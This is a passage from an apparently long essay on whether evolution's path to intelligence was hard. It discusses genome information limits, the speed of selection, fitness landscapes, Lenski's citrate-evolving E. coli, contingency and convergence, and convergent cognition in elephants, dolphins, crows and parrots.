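An organism with ten correct genes and ten question marks has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the good pattern on each trial, so it has about a 62 percent chance of succeeding within 1,000 trials. With five question marks, it needs about 32 trials on average. Because organisms with more correct genes are more likely to find the pattern and tend to find it sooner, selection can favour each additional correct gene, which creates a slope around the isolated peak. A single wrong gene still makes success impossible, so selection removes wrong genes. The last few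 question marks tend to stay, though, because organisms can set them in a handful of trials and would gain little from fixing them genetically.

Nothing an organism learns passes into its genes, but learning can still help evolution search. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning improves the search by giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, populations that could learn found the good pattern after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, while populations that couldn't learn never found it. Even if a non-learner had hit on the perfect genotype, mating would probably have broken it up, leaving less than one perfect offspring on average. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that in a hard search, one learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing and testing a whole new organism, and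 it requires far fewer resources.

The slope doesn't extend far in this model. A thousand random trials can set about ten switches, so if the brain had a thousand connections to get right, learning would help only organisms that already had about 990 of them right. Hinton and Nowlan expected that learning methods that exploit partial success would do better. Their organisms also have to recognize the good pattern when they find it, and that ability has to evolve beforehand.

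How much the Baldwin effect matters in nature depends on what fitness landscapes would look like without learning, which nobody knows. Hinton and Nowlan remark that evolution's success is a good reason to think its landscapes are nicely structured, though learning may provide some of that structure. The observation selection effect weakens this reason in the case of human intelligence.

### What fits in a genome

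Large-brained animals need to learn in any case, because a genome is far too small to describe a large brain. Zador (2019) compares the two in *A critique of pure learning*. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, and each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold about 6 gigabits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with at least a thousand connections each. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Even if the whole genome described wiring, it would be about 600,000 times too small to hold that list.

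The genome of the nematode worm *C. elegans* could list every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and a full list would take only about 60,000 bits. In mammals, the genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead. A short rule can wire any number of neurons. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a regular grid of any size, but the details of a brain's wiring have to come from somewhere else. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* describes genes as specifying the coarse features of a nervous system, which experience then refines, using more information than the genes could hold.

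Zador's main argument, however, is that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and colts can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. He describes two nested loops, in which evolution adjusts the brain's wiring rules over many generations and learning adjusts the connections within one life. The genome therefore gives an animal a large head start in learning, but doesn't specify most of what the adult will know.

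This makes evolution's target much smaller than a finished adult brain. Selection had to find at most 6 gigabits, many of which have nothing to do with the brain, though even a short set of instructions can be very hard to find.

### How fast selection adds information

Selection adds information to a genome by discarding some of the offspring. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If each couple has 16 children and 2 survive, selection has kept one in eight, which adds at most 3 bits, because 8 is 2³. The blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* traces this argument to the geneticist Motoo Kimura's work in the 1950s. On this view, all the genes must share those 3 bits.

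In 1999 the physicist David MacKay calculated that sex greatly raises the limit. In his model, a genome has *G* genes, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation, the less fit half of the offspring die. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation, or about 10,000 bits for a hundred million genes.

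The square root comes from the variation that mixing genes creates among offspring. If each gene is about equally likely to be good or bad, the number of good genes varies among offspring like the number of heads in *G* coin tosses, whose typical spread is proportional to √*G*. Keeping the better half raises the average by a fixed fraction of that spread, and mating then restores the variation. Each death removes bad genes at many places in the genome at once. Without sex, the survivors are soon near-copies of a few ancestors, which leaves little variation to select from.

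MacKay's result requires each gene to contribute the same amount whatever the other genes are, and selection to pick out the better half perfectly. In real organisms, a gene's effect often depends on other genes, as with the antibiotic mutations, and much of survival is luck. Robert Worden's earlier calculation, from 1995, allowed only a small fraction of a bit per generation for any one part of an organism, even with sex. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* suggests that Worden's assumptions may exclude the favourable case of many helpful mutations, random mating and perfect selection.

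The disagreement matters for human evolution since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That was about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations of 25 years. At 1 bit per generation, selection could have added only 240,000 bits in that time, or about 30 kilobytes, so whatever makes human minds different would have to be a fairly small genetic change. At √*G* bits per generation, where *G* is the number of letters in the genome, selection could have rewritten the entire genome, and the limit would not constrain the size of that change. The true limit is presumably somewhere between the two, but that range is too wide to be much help in estimating how large the change was.

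Mutation also destroys information, so some selection only repairs damage. If selection can repair about one letter per generation, and each letter has a 10⁻⁸ chance of mutating, then it can maintain only about 10⁸ meaningful letters, a thirtieth of the human genome. Kimura proposed that mutation rates set a limit of this kind. But an addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reports that simulations of a sexual population did not match the post's result. In one version, the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that holds in general, selection could maintain the whole genome.

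### Why evolution cannot have tried every genome

The computer scientist Eric Baum, in his book *What Is Thought?* (2004), very roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. That is tiny compared with the number of possible genomes. A sequence as long as the human genome can take 4 to the power of 3 billion forms, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. If each of 10⁴⁰ creatures had tested a different sequence, together they could have covered every sequence 66 letters long. With 10³⁰ creatures, the limit would have been about 50 letters, while an average bacterial gene has about 1,000.

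The conclusion holds even if Baum's estimate is far off. Life has had fewer than 10¹⁴ bacterial generations, even if cells always divided every 20 to 30 minutes. If 10³⁰ bacteria were alive in each generation, the total would be 10⁴⁴ bacteria, enough to try every possible DNA sequence of 73 letters. An ordinary gene is much longer than that, so blind enumeration can't explain even one gene, let alone a brain.

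Many different sequences can do the same job, so evolution did not need to find one exact sequence. Experimenters have found working RNA enzymes in pools of random sequences. But Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, show that having many acceptable sequences is not enough to ensure that evolution can find one in a feasible time. The time also depends on *L*, the length of the sequence that has to change. Evolution can cope with long sequences if the time grows as a power of *L* (polynomial time), but not if it multiplies by some factor with every added letter (exponential time).

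In their basic model there is one ideal sequence, and any sequence close enough to it also works. All other sequences are equally fit, so outside the target a population wanders at random. Nearly all DNA sequences differ from the ideal one in about three quarters of their letters, so a wandering population tends to drift out to that distance. Unless the target region extends that far, the expected discovery time is exponential, even for a population that starts just a few mutations outside the target.

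For example, if a gene of 1,000 letters works when at least half of them match the ideal sequence, only about one sequence in 10⁶⁴ works. Running many searches in parallel doesn't turn an exponential time into a polynomial one, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length, *L*.

They propose that evolution gets around this by repeatedly starting near the answer. Genomes sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and the spare copy is free to change. Suppose a copy is 1,000 letters long and two mutations away from a new function. There are 3,000 possible single-letter changes, of which two are right at the first step and one at the second, so about one copy in 4.5 million gets there in its first two mutations. Most copies accumulate other mutations and never reach the new function, but new copies keep appearing,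 and 4.5 million is a small number of tries for a population of bacteria. This works even without any selection along the way.

The pessimistic part of the result depends on the fitness landscape being flat around the target. Chatterjee and colleagues extend it to some landscapes with slopes, but where partial versions improve fitness, as they did in Avida, a population doesn't have to search at random. The optimistic part assumes that evolution has already found something similar to the target. So a new kind of brain that differs from an old one by a few duplicated and modified parts may be easy to evolve, but one that needs many new parts at once, none of them useful alone, would probably never appear.

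Palermo (2020), reviewing Baum's book, explains that evolution did a vast amount of computation and compressed the results into a compact genome. Baum thinks this compactness makes the resulting minds general, much as a short theory that fits a lot of data is likely to fit new data too. Palermo points out that this doesn't by itself explain what is special about human intelligence, since other animals also have compact genomes.

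### Targets that selection cannot reach in time

In his 2009 theory of evolvability, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant tried to define in general what evolution can find. He treats an organism as a rule that turns conditions into responses, such as which proteins to make when certain chemicals are present. Its fitness depends on how often its response matches the ideal one. A class of rules is evolvable if a population can get close to the ideal rule, whichever member of the class that is, and the generations, organisms and experiences needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

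In Valiant's model, selection depends only on each variant's average performance, not on which responses were wrong. Some rules are therefore learnable but not evolvable. Suppose the ideal response depends on whether an odd number of chemicals from a particular set is present. If the chemicals occur at random, any guess based on the wrong set will be right exactly half the time, however close that set is to the correct one, so selection can't favor guesses that are nearly right. But a learner who can examine individual cases can work out the set with simple algebra. The theory assumes a fixed ideal and a fixed distribution of experiences, which are rare in nature, but it shows how much a search can lose when its only feedback is an average score.

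The climb to a fitness peak may take too many steps even when every step uphill is available. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Srivastava et al., 2026) distinguishes this problem from the better-known one of getting stuck on a low peak. It describes landscapes that Artem Kaznatcheev constructed in 2019, each with a single peak. If a population on these landscapes always takes the steepest step, the number of steps to the peak grows faster than any power of the number of genes. In one example with 120 genes, a population taking one step per second would need longer than the time since the Big Bang to reach the peak.

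A short uphill path may exist even when selection takes a long one. Kaznatcheev's earlier paper, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), describes single-peaked landscapes on *n* genes in which every genotype can reach the peak in fewer than *n* uphill steps. Selection that takes uphill steps at random still tends to follow an extremely long path, because the short path can't be recognized from its first step.

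The 2013 paper also gives a broader result for a standard family of landscapes, in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of two others. On some of these landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. If some problems of this type have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe, then no evolutionary process of any kind can quickly reach a peak on every landscape in the family.

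Mathematicians built these landscapes as worst cases. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from them, because nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature or exist there at all, and the models leave out drift, tunnelling and much else. A population can also become more intelligent without reaching a peak, since it improves as it climbs.

The odd-number rule defeats a search that learns only from total scores, so engineers can avoid it by looking at individual errors. But the broader result in Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper would apply to any efficient algorithm, including those engineers design. If the landscape that leads to general intelligence were the kind this result covers, human designers would have no general shortcut that evolution lacked.

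## Would evolution repeat itself? Evidence on contingency and convergence

Although biologists cannot map the landscape between early animals and human brains, they can ask whether populations that face the same conditions evolve in the same way. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that over long stretches of time they would not. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, he imagined rewinding the history of life to some distant point and letting it run again. He doubted that "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again", even in a million replays. His reason was contingency, meaning that outcomes depend on chance events or on the path that life took earlier. Gould thought nobody could perform the experiment, but *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many small versions of it that biologists have since run.

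The best-known reply came from another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, who argues that physical and functional constraints leave organisms only a few good ways to survive. In his words, "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". Separate lineages therefore repeatedly evolve similar traits, which is called convergent evolution. In *Evolution* (2010), he extends the argument to microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved a rotary motor that drives a whip-like tail, and members of both groups adapted in similar ways to very hot or very salty water. He suggests that microbes on other planets may be more predictable than people expect.

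Gould and Conway Morris could both be right. On a narrow reading, Gould doubts only that a species like ours would evolve again, and a forecast about general intelligence doesn't require such a species. If a replay of evolution produced no primates, but some descendant of crows or octopuses built radio telescopes, the search for intelligence would still have succeeded.

### Chance and dependence on history

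The philosopher John Beatty noticed that Gould had described two different experiments. Sometimes Gould restarted the tape from exactly the same state, which tests for chance, because any difference in the outcome must come from random events such as which mutations arise. At other times he changed a small detail at the start, which tests whether the outcome depends on history, meaning that it becomes possible or likely only after certain earlier events.

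In practice, chance and history work together. Mutations arise by chance, and each one that spreads affects which later mutations will help. Someone re-running evolution can only try again if success is purely a matter of chance. But if success depends on history, some runs become far more promising than others partway through, and copying those would work better than starting over.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

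In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day his laboratory moves 1 percent of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria grow for six or seven generations. Every 500 generations it freezes a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria revive when thawed, so researchers can restart evolution from any of these samples. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present.

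After more than 65,000 generations, the twelve populations had changed in similar ways. All grew faster than their ancestor and had larger cells. They had mutations in many of the same genes, though rarely the same mutations. In one population, however, bacteria that could use citrate had appeared by generation 31,500. Within about 2,000 generations they had become dominant, and the population had grown several-fold. As of 2018, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability, although citrate was available to them too.

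One success in twelve tries is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.2 and 38 percent. It also doesn't show whether the population was waiting for one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred at any time, or needed other mutations first.

In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this by restarting evolution from frozen samples. If earlier mutations mattered, bacteria from later samples should be more likely to evolve citrate use again. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the ancestral type, or among 9 × 10¹² cells from 60 early clones. The ancestral result puts the ancestor's rate of evolving citrate use below about 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. Altogether the team replayed evolution from 270 clones and got 17 citrate-using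 mutants, all from clones frozen at generation 20,000 or later.

For *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), Blount, Barrick and colleagues then sequenced genomes from the population's history. Three lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before citrate use emerged. In the replays, 8 of the 37 clones from the lineage that eventually evolved citrate use had produced citrate users, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 from the other two lineages. The team inferred that at least two earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve, one before the three lineages split and one only in the lineage that later evolved it.

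The final step was simple. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is off when oxygen is present. An accidental duplication put a copy of it next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen. Blount and colleagues put many copies of this new arrangement into the ancestor and into a member of each lineage. All four could then grow on citrate, but only the bacterium from the winning lineage grew quickly and reliably. The same mutation therefore helped a bacterium much more if it had the right history. That exact mutation wasn't required, since various duplications, pieces of mobile DNA and an inversion also switched the gene on in the replays.

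Competition also affected the timing. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that the key mutation was slightly useful in the ancestor but harmful in some of its descendants. Even where the mutation was useful, early citrate users would have lost out to rivals that were making large gains on glucose. Once those gains became rarer, a weak citrate user could survive long enough to improve. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015) identifies an earlier mutation that helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product, and later happened to help save the first citrate users from extinction.

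An engineer could exploit this kind of history if she could detect it. Suppose success requires two events in sequence, each with a one-in-ten chance, and each stage takes one unit of computing. Running both stages every time would take about 100 full runs, or 200 units. If she could recognize when the first event had happened and start each second-stage try from a copy of that run, she would need about ten tries at each stage, or 20 units in total. But Blount and colleagues knew of no visible trait that marked bacteria with the helpful earlier mutations, so they could identify them only by letting the bacteria evolve and seeing which succeeded.

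### Was the long wait an artefact?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the wait for citrate use in Lenski's experiment had little to do with history. They grew *E. coli* on citrate with very little or no other food, and in most of their experiments transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first appeared within about 12 generations, and efficient citrate users evolved within 100. Lenski's strain evolved citrate use in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks, and another common laboratory strain did so in 15 of 16. The mutations were of the same general kind as those in Lenski's experiment. They concluded that the rarity of citrate use in his experiment was "an artifact of the experimental conditions".

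Blount and Lenski replied on Lenski's blog, and according to Sandwalk (2016), another blog about evolution, they addressed the speed of the new results. Blount, Lenski and Losos later wrote that obtaining these mutants had required "prolonged, intense, and focused selection". Twelve generations also took longer than it sounds. The earliest citrate user from the weekly transfers took 19 days to appear, and its ancestors had spent most of that time starving.

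The two sets of results are fairly consistent. When Blount and colleagues rebuilt an early citrate user, it took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate. In Lenski's experiment the next transfer came within 24 hours, so the bacterium had little chance to use citrate, whereas a week gave it plenty of time. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that citrate use is not intrinsically rare, but not that earlier mutations were irrelevant under Lenski's conditions, where early and late clones had differed greatly in the replays.

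So a success rate applies to a particular starting genome in a particular environment, and changing the environment can raise it enormously. This is encouraging for engineers, who choose their own tests, as long as they know what to reward. But the bacteria in both laboratories already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell. When Van Hofwegen and colleagues deleted that gene, no citrate users evolved. Direct selection sped up the last stage of evolving citrate use, and the experiment doesn't estimate how long evolution took to produce the gene.

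### The same function from different mutations

Experiments with bacteria can replay only a few decades of evolution. Joseph Thornton's group at the University of Chicago goes back much further by reconstructing ancient proteins from the sequences of living species. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) used this method on the BCL-2 family, proteins that help control whether an animal cell kills itself. Some members of the family bind strongly to two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, while others bind only to BID.

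The team put each of six starting proteins, two from modern humans and four reconstructed ancestors, into viruses that could spread only if the protein acquired a new binding pattern. Three proteins had to lose the ability to bind NOXA, and three had to gain it. The team ran the experiment four separate times for each protein, and each run lasted four days, or about 100 rounds of viral reproduction.

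All 24 runs reached the required function, but rarely through the same changes. Of 100 changes that became reasonably common in at least one run, 73 appeared in only one. Because of chance, two runs that began with the same protein differed, on average, in 78 percent of their changes, compared with 92 percent for runs that began with different proteins. The effect of history grew with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins. Between the two human proteins, whose common ancestor dates from around the origin of animals, this effect was about three times as large as the effect of chance.

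To see why, Xie and colleagues moved successful sets of mutations from one starting protein into another. In 11 of 12 cases, the mutations no longer produced the required binding. The proteins had diverged so much that mutations that worked in one usually failed or did harm in another.

They also selected for a pattern that had never evolved in the family's history, binding to NOXA but not BID. A human protein that bound both partners evolved this pattern readily. Two laboratory-evolved proteins went extinct under the same selection, even though they also bound both partners at the start.

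In this experiment, evolution repeated itself every time at the level of function but almost never at the level of mutations. The consistency in function was partly due to the design, which combined strong selection, huge populations and high mutation rates with a target that a few mutations could reach. Conditions would be less favourable for a trait that needs many new parts.

Other experiments show a similar pattern. Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 studies of 17 species and found that populations tend to evolve most alike in overall fitness, less alike in particular traits, and least alike in their genes. In one study, biologists took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and grew its descendants on another sugar, maltose. The clones' fitness on maltose varied widely at first, but after 1,000 generations their descendants were about equally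 fit. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) reports that viruses' evolutionary history affected their genes but not their traits.

But equal fitness in one environment can hide differences that matter in the next, as the two proteins that died out illustrate. Evolution can also repeat itself and still depend on history. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) describes starving bacteria that repeatedly acquired the same adaptations, although many of the mutations helped only after certain others had occurred. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which history restricted how far *E. coli* could diversify.

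### Lizards, eyes and inherited parts

Islands provide longer replays of evolution. On Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, small lizards called anoles have specialized in different parts of the trees. Long-legged species run on the lower trunks, short-legged ones creep along twigs, and others with large toe pads live among the leaves. In 1998 Jonathan Losos and colleagues used DNA to show that these types had mostly evolved separately on each island, instead of evolving once and spreading. Field experiments support the idea that the lizards' bodies adapted to where they live, since lizards that had to live on narrow perches evolved shorter legs.

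This repetition is impressive, but every island began with anoles that had similar bodies and genes and colonized similar forests. The result shows what anoles tend to become on a large Caribbean island, but not how likely anoles were to evolve in the first place. New Zealand shows what can happen with a different starting point. It had no native land mammals except bats, and evolution there produced kiwis, moas, flightless parrots and giant snails. Blount, Lenski and Losos point out that the resulting ecosystem looks like no other on Earth.

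Shared starting points are harder to spot in distant relatives. Vertebrates and octopuses both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses light onto a sensitive surface. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, describe such eyes as having "totally independent origins". This is reasonable for the whole eye, because the last common ancestor of the two groups had nothing so elaborate. But both groups inherited opsins, the proteins that detect light, and a gene called PAX6 that helps start eye development. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on the mouse version of PAX6 in fruit fly tissue that normally forms legs and wings, and extra fly eyes grew there.

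Few biologists had expected this. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, recall that the biologist Ernst Mayr had dismissed the search for shared genes as "quite futile" except in very close relatives. They add that the idea of a single master gene for each organ soon proved too simple, since organs develop through networks of genes. Even so, octopuses and vertebrates began with some of the same parts, so their eyes suggest that camera eyes evolve fairly easily in animals that already have those parts. Some single-celled organisms also have a lens in front of a light-sensitive surface, and they cannot have inherited the animal genes for building eyes. They are therefore better evidence than the octopus that optics itself favours this design.

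Some biologists call a repeated trait "parallel" when the lineages started from the same inherited machinery and "convergent" when they didn't. Blount, Lenski and Losos use one word for both because the line is often unclear. The philosopher Russell Powell thinks the distinction is essential. In his 2020 book *Contingency and Convergence*, he argues that if two lineages repeat an outcome because they inherited the same machinery, the repetition depends on an ancestor that might never have existed, so it is not evidence against Gould's view. Powell considers animal body plans likely to be accidents of this sort, but thinks the evidence for repeated evolution is stronger for minds.

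### What a list of convergences leaves out

Conway Morris and others have compiled long lists of convergent traits. Blount, Lenski and Losos accept that convergence is more common than most biologists would have guessed a few decades ago, but they point out that such lists leave out the lineages that faced the same conditions and evolved something else. Sabre teeth, for example, evolved at least five times among meat-eating mammals. That makes them close to inevitable if six lineages had the opportunity, but rare if a thousand did. Usually nobody knows how many lineages had the opportunity.

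A sceptic can also list animals with combinations of traits that apparently evolved only once, such as elephants, chameleons, the platypus, octopuses and humans. But a match may exist that nobody has found. Cuba's slow, chameleon-like anoles seemed to have no counterpart on the other islands until 2016, when Luke Mahler and colleagues described a similar lizard from Hispaniola.

Both lists also depend on how broadly the compiler describes each trait. Almost any trait can be made to look convergent by describing it broadly enough, or unique by describing it narrowly enough. Powered flight evolved in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but flight with feathers evolved only in birds and their close relatives. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger.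 They are an example of convergence if the trait is digging grubs out of wood, but not if it is the anatomy they use to do it.

### Which convergences bear on the difficulty of intelligence

Engineers want to build general intelligence, and it doesn't matter to them whether evolution would produce the same brain regions or genes again. For this question, anyone counting origins of intelligence should therefore define it by a test of ability, chosen before looking at which animals pass.

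The animals that pass also have to lie outside the human line of descent, because observers were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors. Their last common ancestor with humans, or with each other, must also have lacked the ability. The more of the necessary traits that ancestor already had, the less we can learn from a second origin. If it had neurons and a simple brain, two clever descendants are evidence about how hard it is to get from simple brains to clever ones. They don't show how hard it was to evolve neurons, just as the bacteria don't show how hard it was to evolve a citrate transporter.

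The number of times an ability evolved should also be compared with the number of lineages that could have evolved it, and a low success rate per lineage doesn't imply a low success rate per planet. Suppose that 30 lineages had the right starting traits and enough time, and 3 of them evolved the ability, a rate of about 10 percent. If the lineages were independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 would succeed in a replay would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. Gould could then be right that no particular lineage was likely to evolve the ability, even though it was very likely to evolve somewhere on the planet.

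Independence is a big assumption, though, because lineages on one planet share ancestors, an atmosphere and occasional catastrophes. If their common ancestor had lacked something essential, all 30 lineages might have failed together, like the flasks of bacteria without the transporter gene. The 96 percent figure therefore applies only to replays that begin with that ancestor.

Repeated origins are also evidence only for the level of ability that the lineages reached. Two lineages as clever as crows may differ in how close they are to becoming as clever as people, just as BCL-2 proteins with the same abilities differed completely in whether they could evolve the next ability.

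## Complex cognition that evolved more than once

Several animals outside the human lineage use tools, give up food now for better food later, or remember what they found where. How much their abilities reveal about the difficulty of evolving intelligence depends on what they inherited from ancestors they share with humans. Chimpanzees inherited nearly everything the first humans did, whereas octopuses and humans share little from their last common ancestor beyond neurons and many of the genes that build them.

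The table below runs from close relatives to distant ones. Many of its neuron counts come from a method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005. Researchers dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei of neurons, and count a sample. The pallium is the part of the forebrain that forms the cortex in mammals. For comparison, a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex.

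| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Brain weight | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 6.3–5.5 million years ago | about 400 g | 6–7 billion in the cortex |
| Bottlenose dolphin | over 95 million | about 1.6 kg | disputed |
| African elephant | roughly 100 million | about 4.6 kg | 257 billion, with 5.6 billion in the cortex |
| Raven | about 320 million | 14 g | 2.2 billion, with 1.2 billion in the pallium |
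| Blue-and-yellow macaw | about 320 million | 21 g | 3.1 billion, with 1.9 billion in the pallium |
| Common octopus | over 500 million | brain spread over many lobes | about 500 million, most of them in the arms |
| Honeybee | over 500 million | about 1 mg | just under 1 million |

Total neuron counts can be misleading. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement.

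### Apes, elephants and dolphins

Great apes are useful here mainly for comparison. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans would choose a suitable tool, carry it to a waiting room, and bring it back an hour later, or in some tests the next morning, to get food from a device. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of humans and the other great apes could already do something similar, so ape planning doesn't count as a second origin.

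Elephants and dolphins are better evidence, because the ancestors they share with humans were small mammals with small brains. In 2011 Joshua Plotnik and colleagues gave pairs of Asian elephants a table of food that moved within reach only if both animals pulled on a rope. If one pulled alone, the rope slid away. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner.

Elephants can also seem unintelligent. Moti Nissani trained some to take a lid off a bucket to reach food, then put the lid on the ground beside the open bucket. The elephants kept tossing the lid aside before they ate, as if they had learned a routine without understanding why it worked. Yet in 2011 Preston Foerder and colleagues described a young elephant, Kandula, who rolled a plastic cube under hanging fruit and stood on it. He had ignored the sticks the researchers provided, perhaps because an elephant holding a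 stick in its trunk can't use the trunk to smell and feel for food.

*Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) describes a test of imitation in dolphins. Two dolphins floated side by side, separated by a partition that let them see each other but not each other's trainer. One dolphin performed an action, and the second dolphin's trainer signalled it to copy the action or do something else. The dolphins copied familiar and new actions. They later copied people, including people on a television screen, using the tail in place of a leg. Dolphins have also indicated when they were unsure which of two sounds was higher.

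The neuroscientist Paul Manger has argued that whales and dolphins evolved large brains to produce heat rather than to think. In his view, their brains gained many heat-producing support cells as the oceans cooled about 34 million years ago. Marino and colleagues reply that the bodies of toothed whales shrank during that period, when cold should have favored larger bodies, and that the whales' ancestors were already large enough to cope with the cold.

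Neuron counts haven't settled the matter. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel expected only a few billion, based on how neuron numbers change with brain size in the whales' land relatives.

The whale cortex also lacks a distinct layer IV, which receives most incoming sensory signals in other mammals, so it is probably wired differently. But whales, elephants and humans all inherited their cortex from a common mammalian ancestor. Their abilities are evidence that a small mammal's brain can evolve into a clever one in several ways, but not evidence about how hard the cortex itself was to evolve.

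### Crows and parrots

Birds have no neocortex, which makes them a more demanding test. Corvids (crows, ravens and jays) and parrots have done well on many of the tasks that researchers use with apes. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün compares the abilities of a bird with a 10-gram brain to those of a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. This is partly because birds' neurons are tightly packed. A chimpanzee's brain weighs almost thirty times as much as a raven's, but its cortex has only about five times as many neurons as the raven's pallium.

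In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested whether ravens could plan for something other than hiding food, which they do by instinct. Five ravens learned to open a box by dropping in a stone. The researchers took the box away and later offered each raven a tray with the stone and several useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the raven chose. The ravens chose the stone about 80 percent of the time, and they also did well when they had to wait 17 hours. When the tray also held a small piece of food, they usually took the stone instead, which led to a better reward later.

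Critics, including Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf, pointed out that the ravens had used the stone to get food many times during training, so they might have come to like it without thinking about the future. Johan Lind simulated a learner that could attach value only to objects and actions that had led to rewards before, and its results were much like the ravens'.

A 2020 experiment on New Caledonian crows by Markus Boeckle and colleagues, including Taylor and Suddendorf, addressed much of this objection. The crows saw a baited device, chose from five objects 5 minutes later, and got access to the device 10 minutes after that. The tool they needed depended on the device they had seen. The crows chose the right tool and ignored others that had been useful before, so a general liking for useful tools can't explain the result. However, they had practised the sequence of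 events, and the wait was short.

Parrots have done well on different problems. In 2020 Amalia Bastos and Taylor taught six kea, large parrots from New Zealand, that black tokens earned food and orange ones did not. The kea then watched a person take a token from each of two jars, keeping both tokens hidden. They preferred the hand that had reached into the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens, even when both jars contained the same number of black tokens.

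### Karten, Puelles and the bird brain

The intelligence of birds and mammals is largely a single evolutionary success if both groups inherited the circuits behind these abilities from a common ancestor, but closer to two if the circuits evolved separately in each group.

In mammals, most of the pallium becomes the neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. A bird's pallium consists mainly of clusters of neurons. The largest group of clusters is the dorsal ventricular ridge, or DVR. A smaller region, the hyperpallium, lies above it, roughly where a mammal has neocortex. For the first half of the 20th century, neuroanatomists took the lack of layers as a sign that birds acted mostly by reflex.

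In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains and found a circuit similar to one in mammals. In both groups, one set of neurons in the pallium receives sensory signals relayed by the thalamus. These neurons pass the signals to a second set, which combines them, and a third set sends the results to other parts of the brain. In mammals the three sets lie mostly in different layers of the cortex, while in birds they lie in different clusters within the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor.

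A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and concluded instead that the neocortex and the DVR had evolved separately. The neocortex grows from the upper, or dorsal, part of the embryonic pallium, but most of the DVR grows from the lower, or ventral, part. In mammals the ventral part mostly produces part of the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and areas that process smell.

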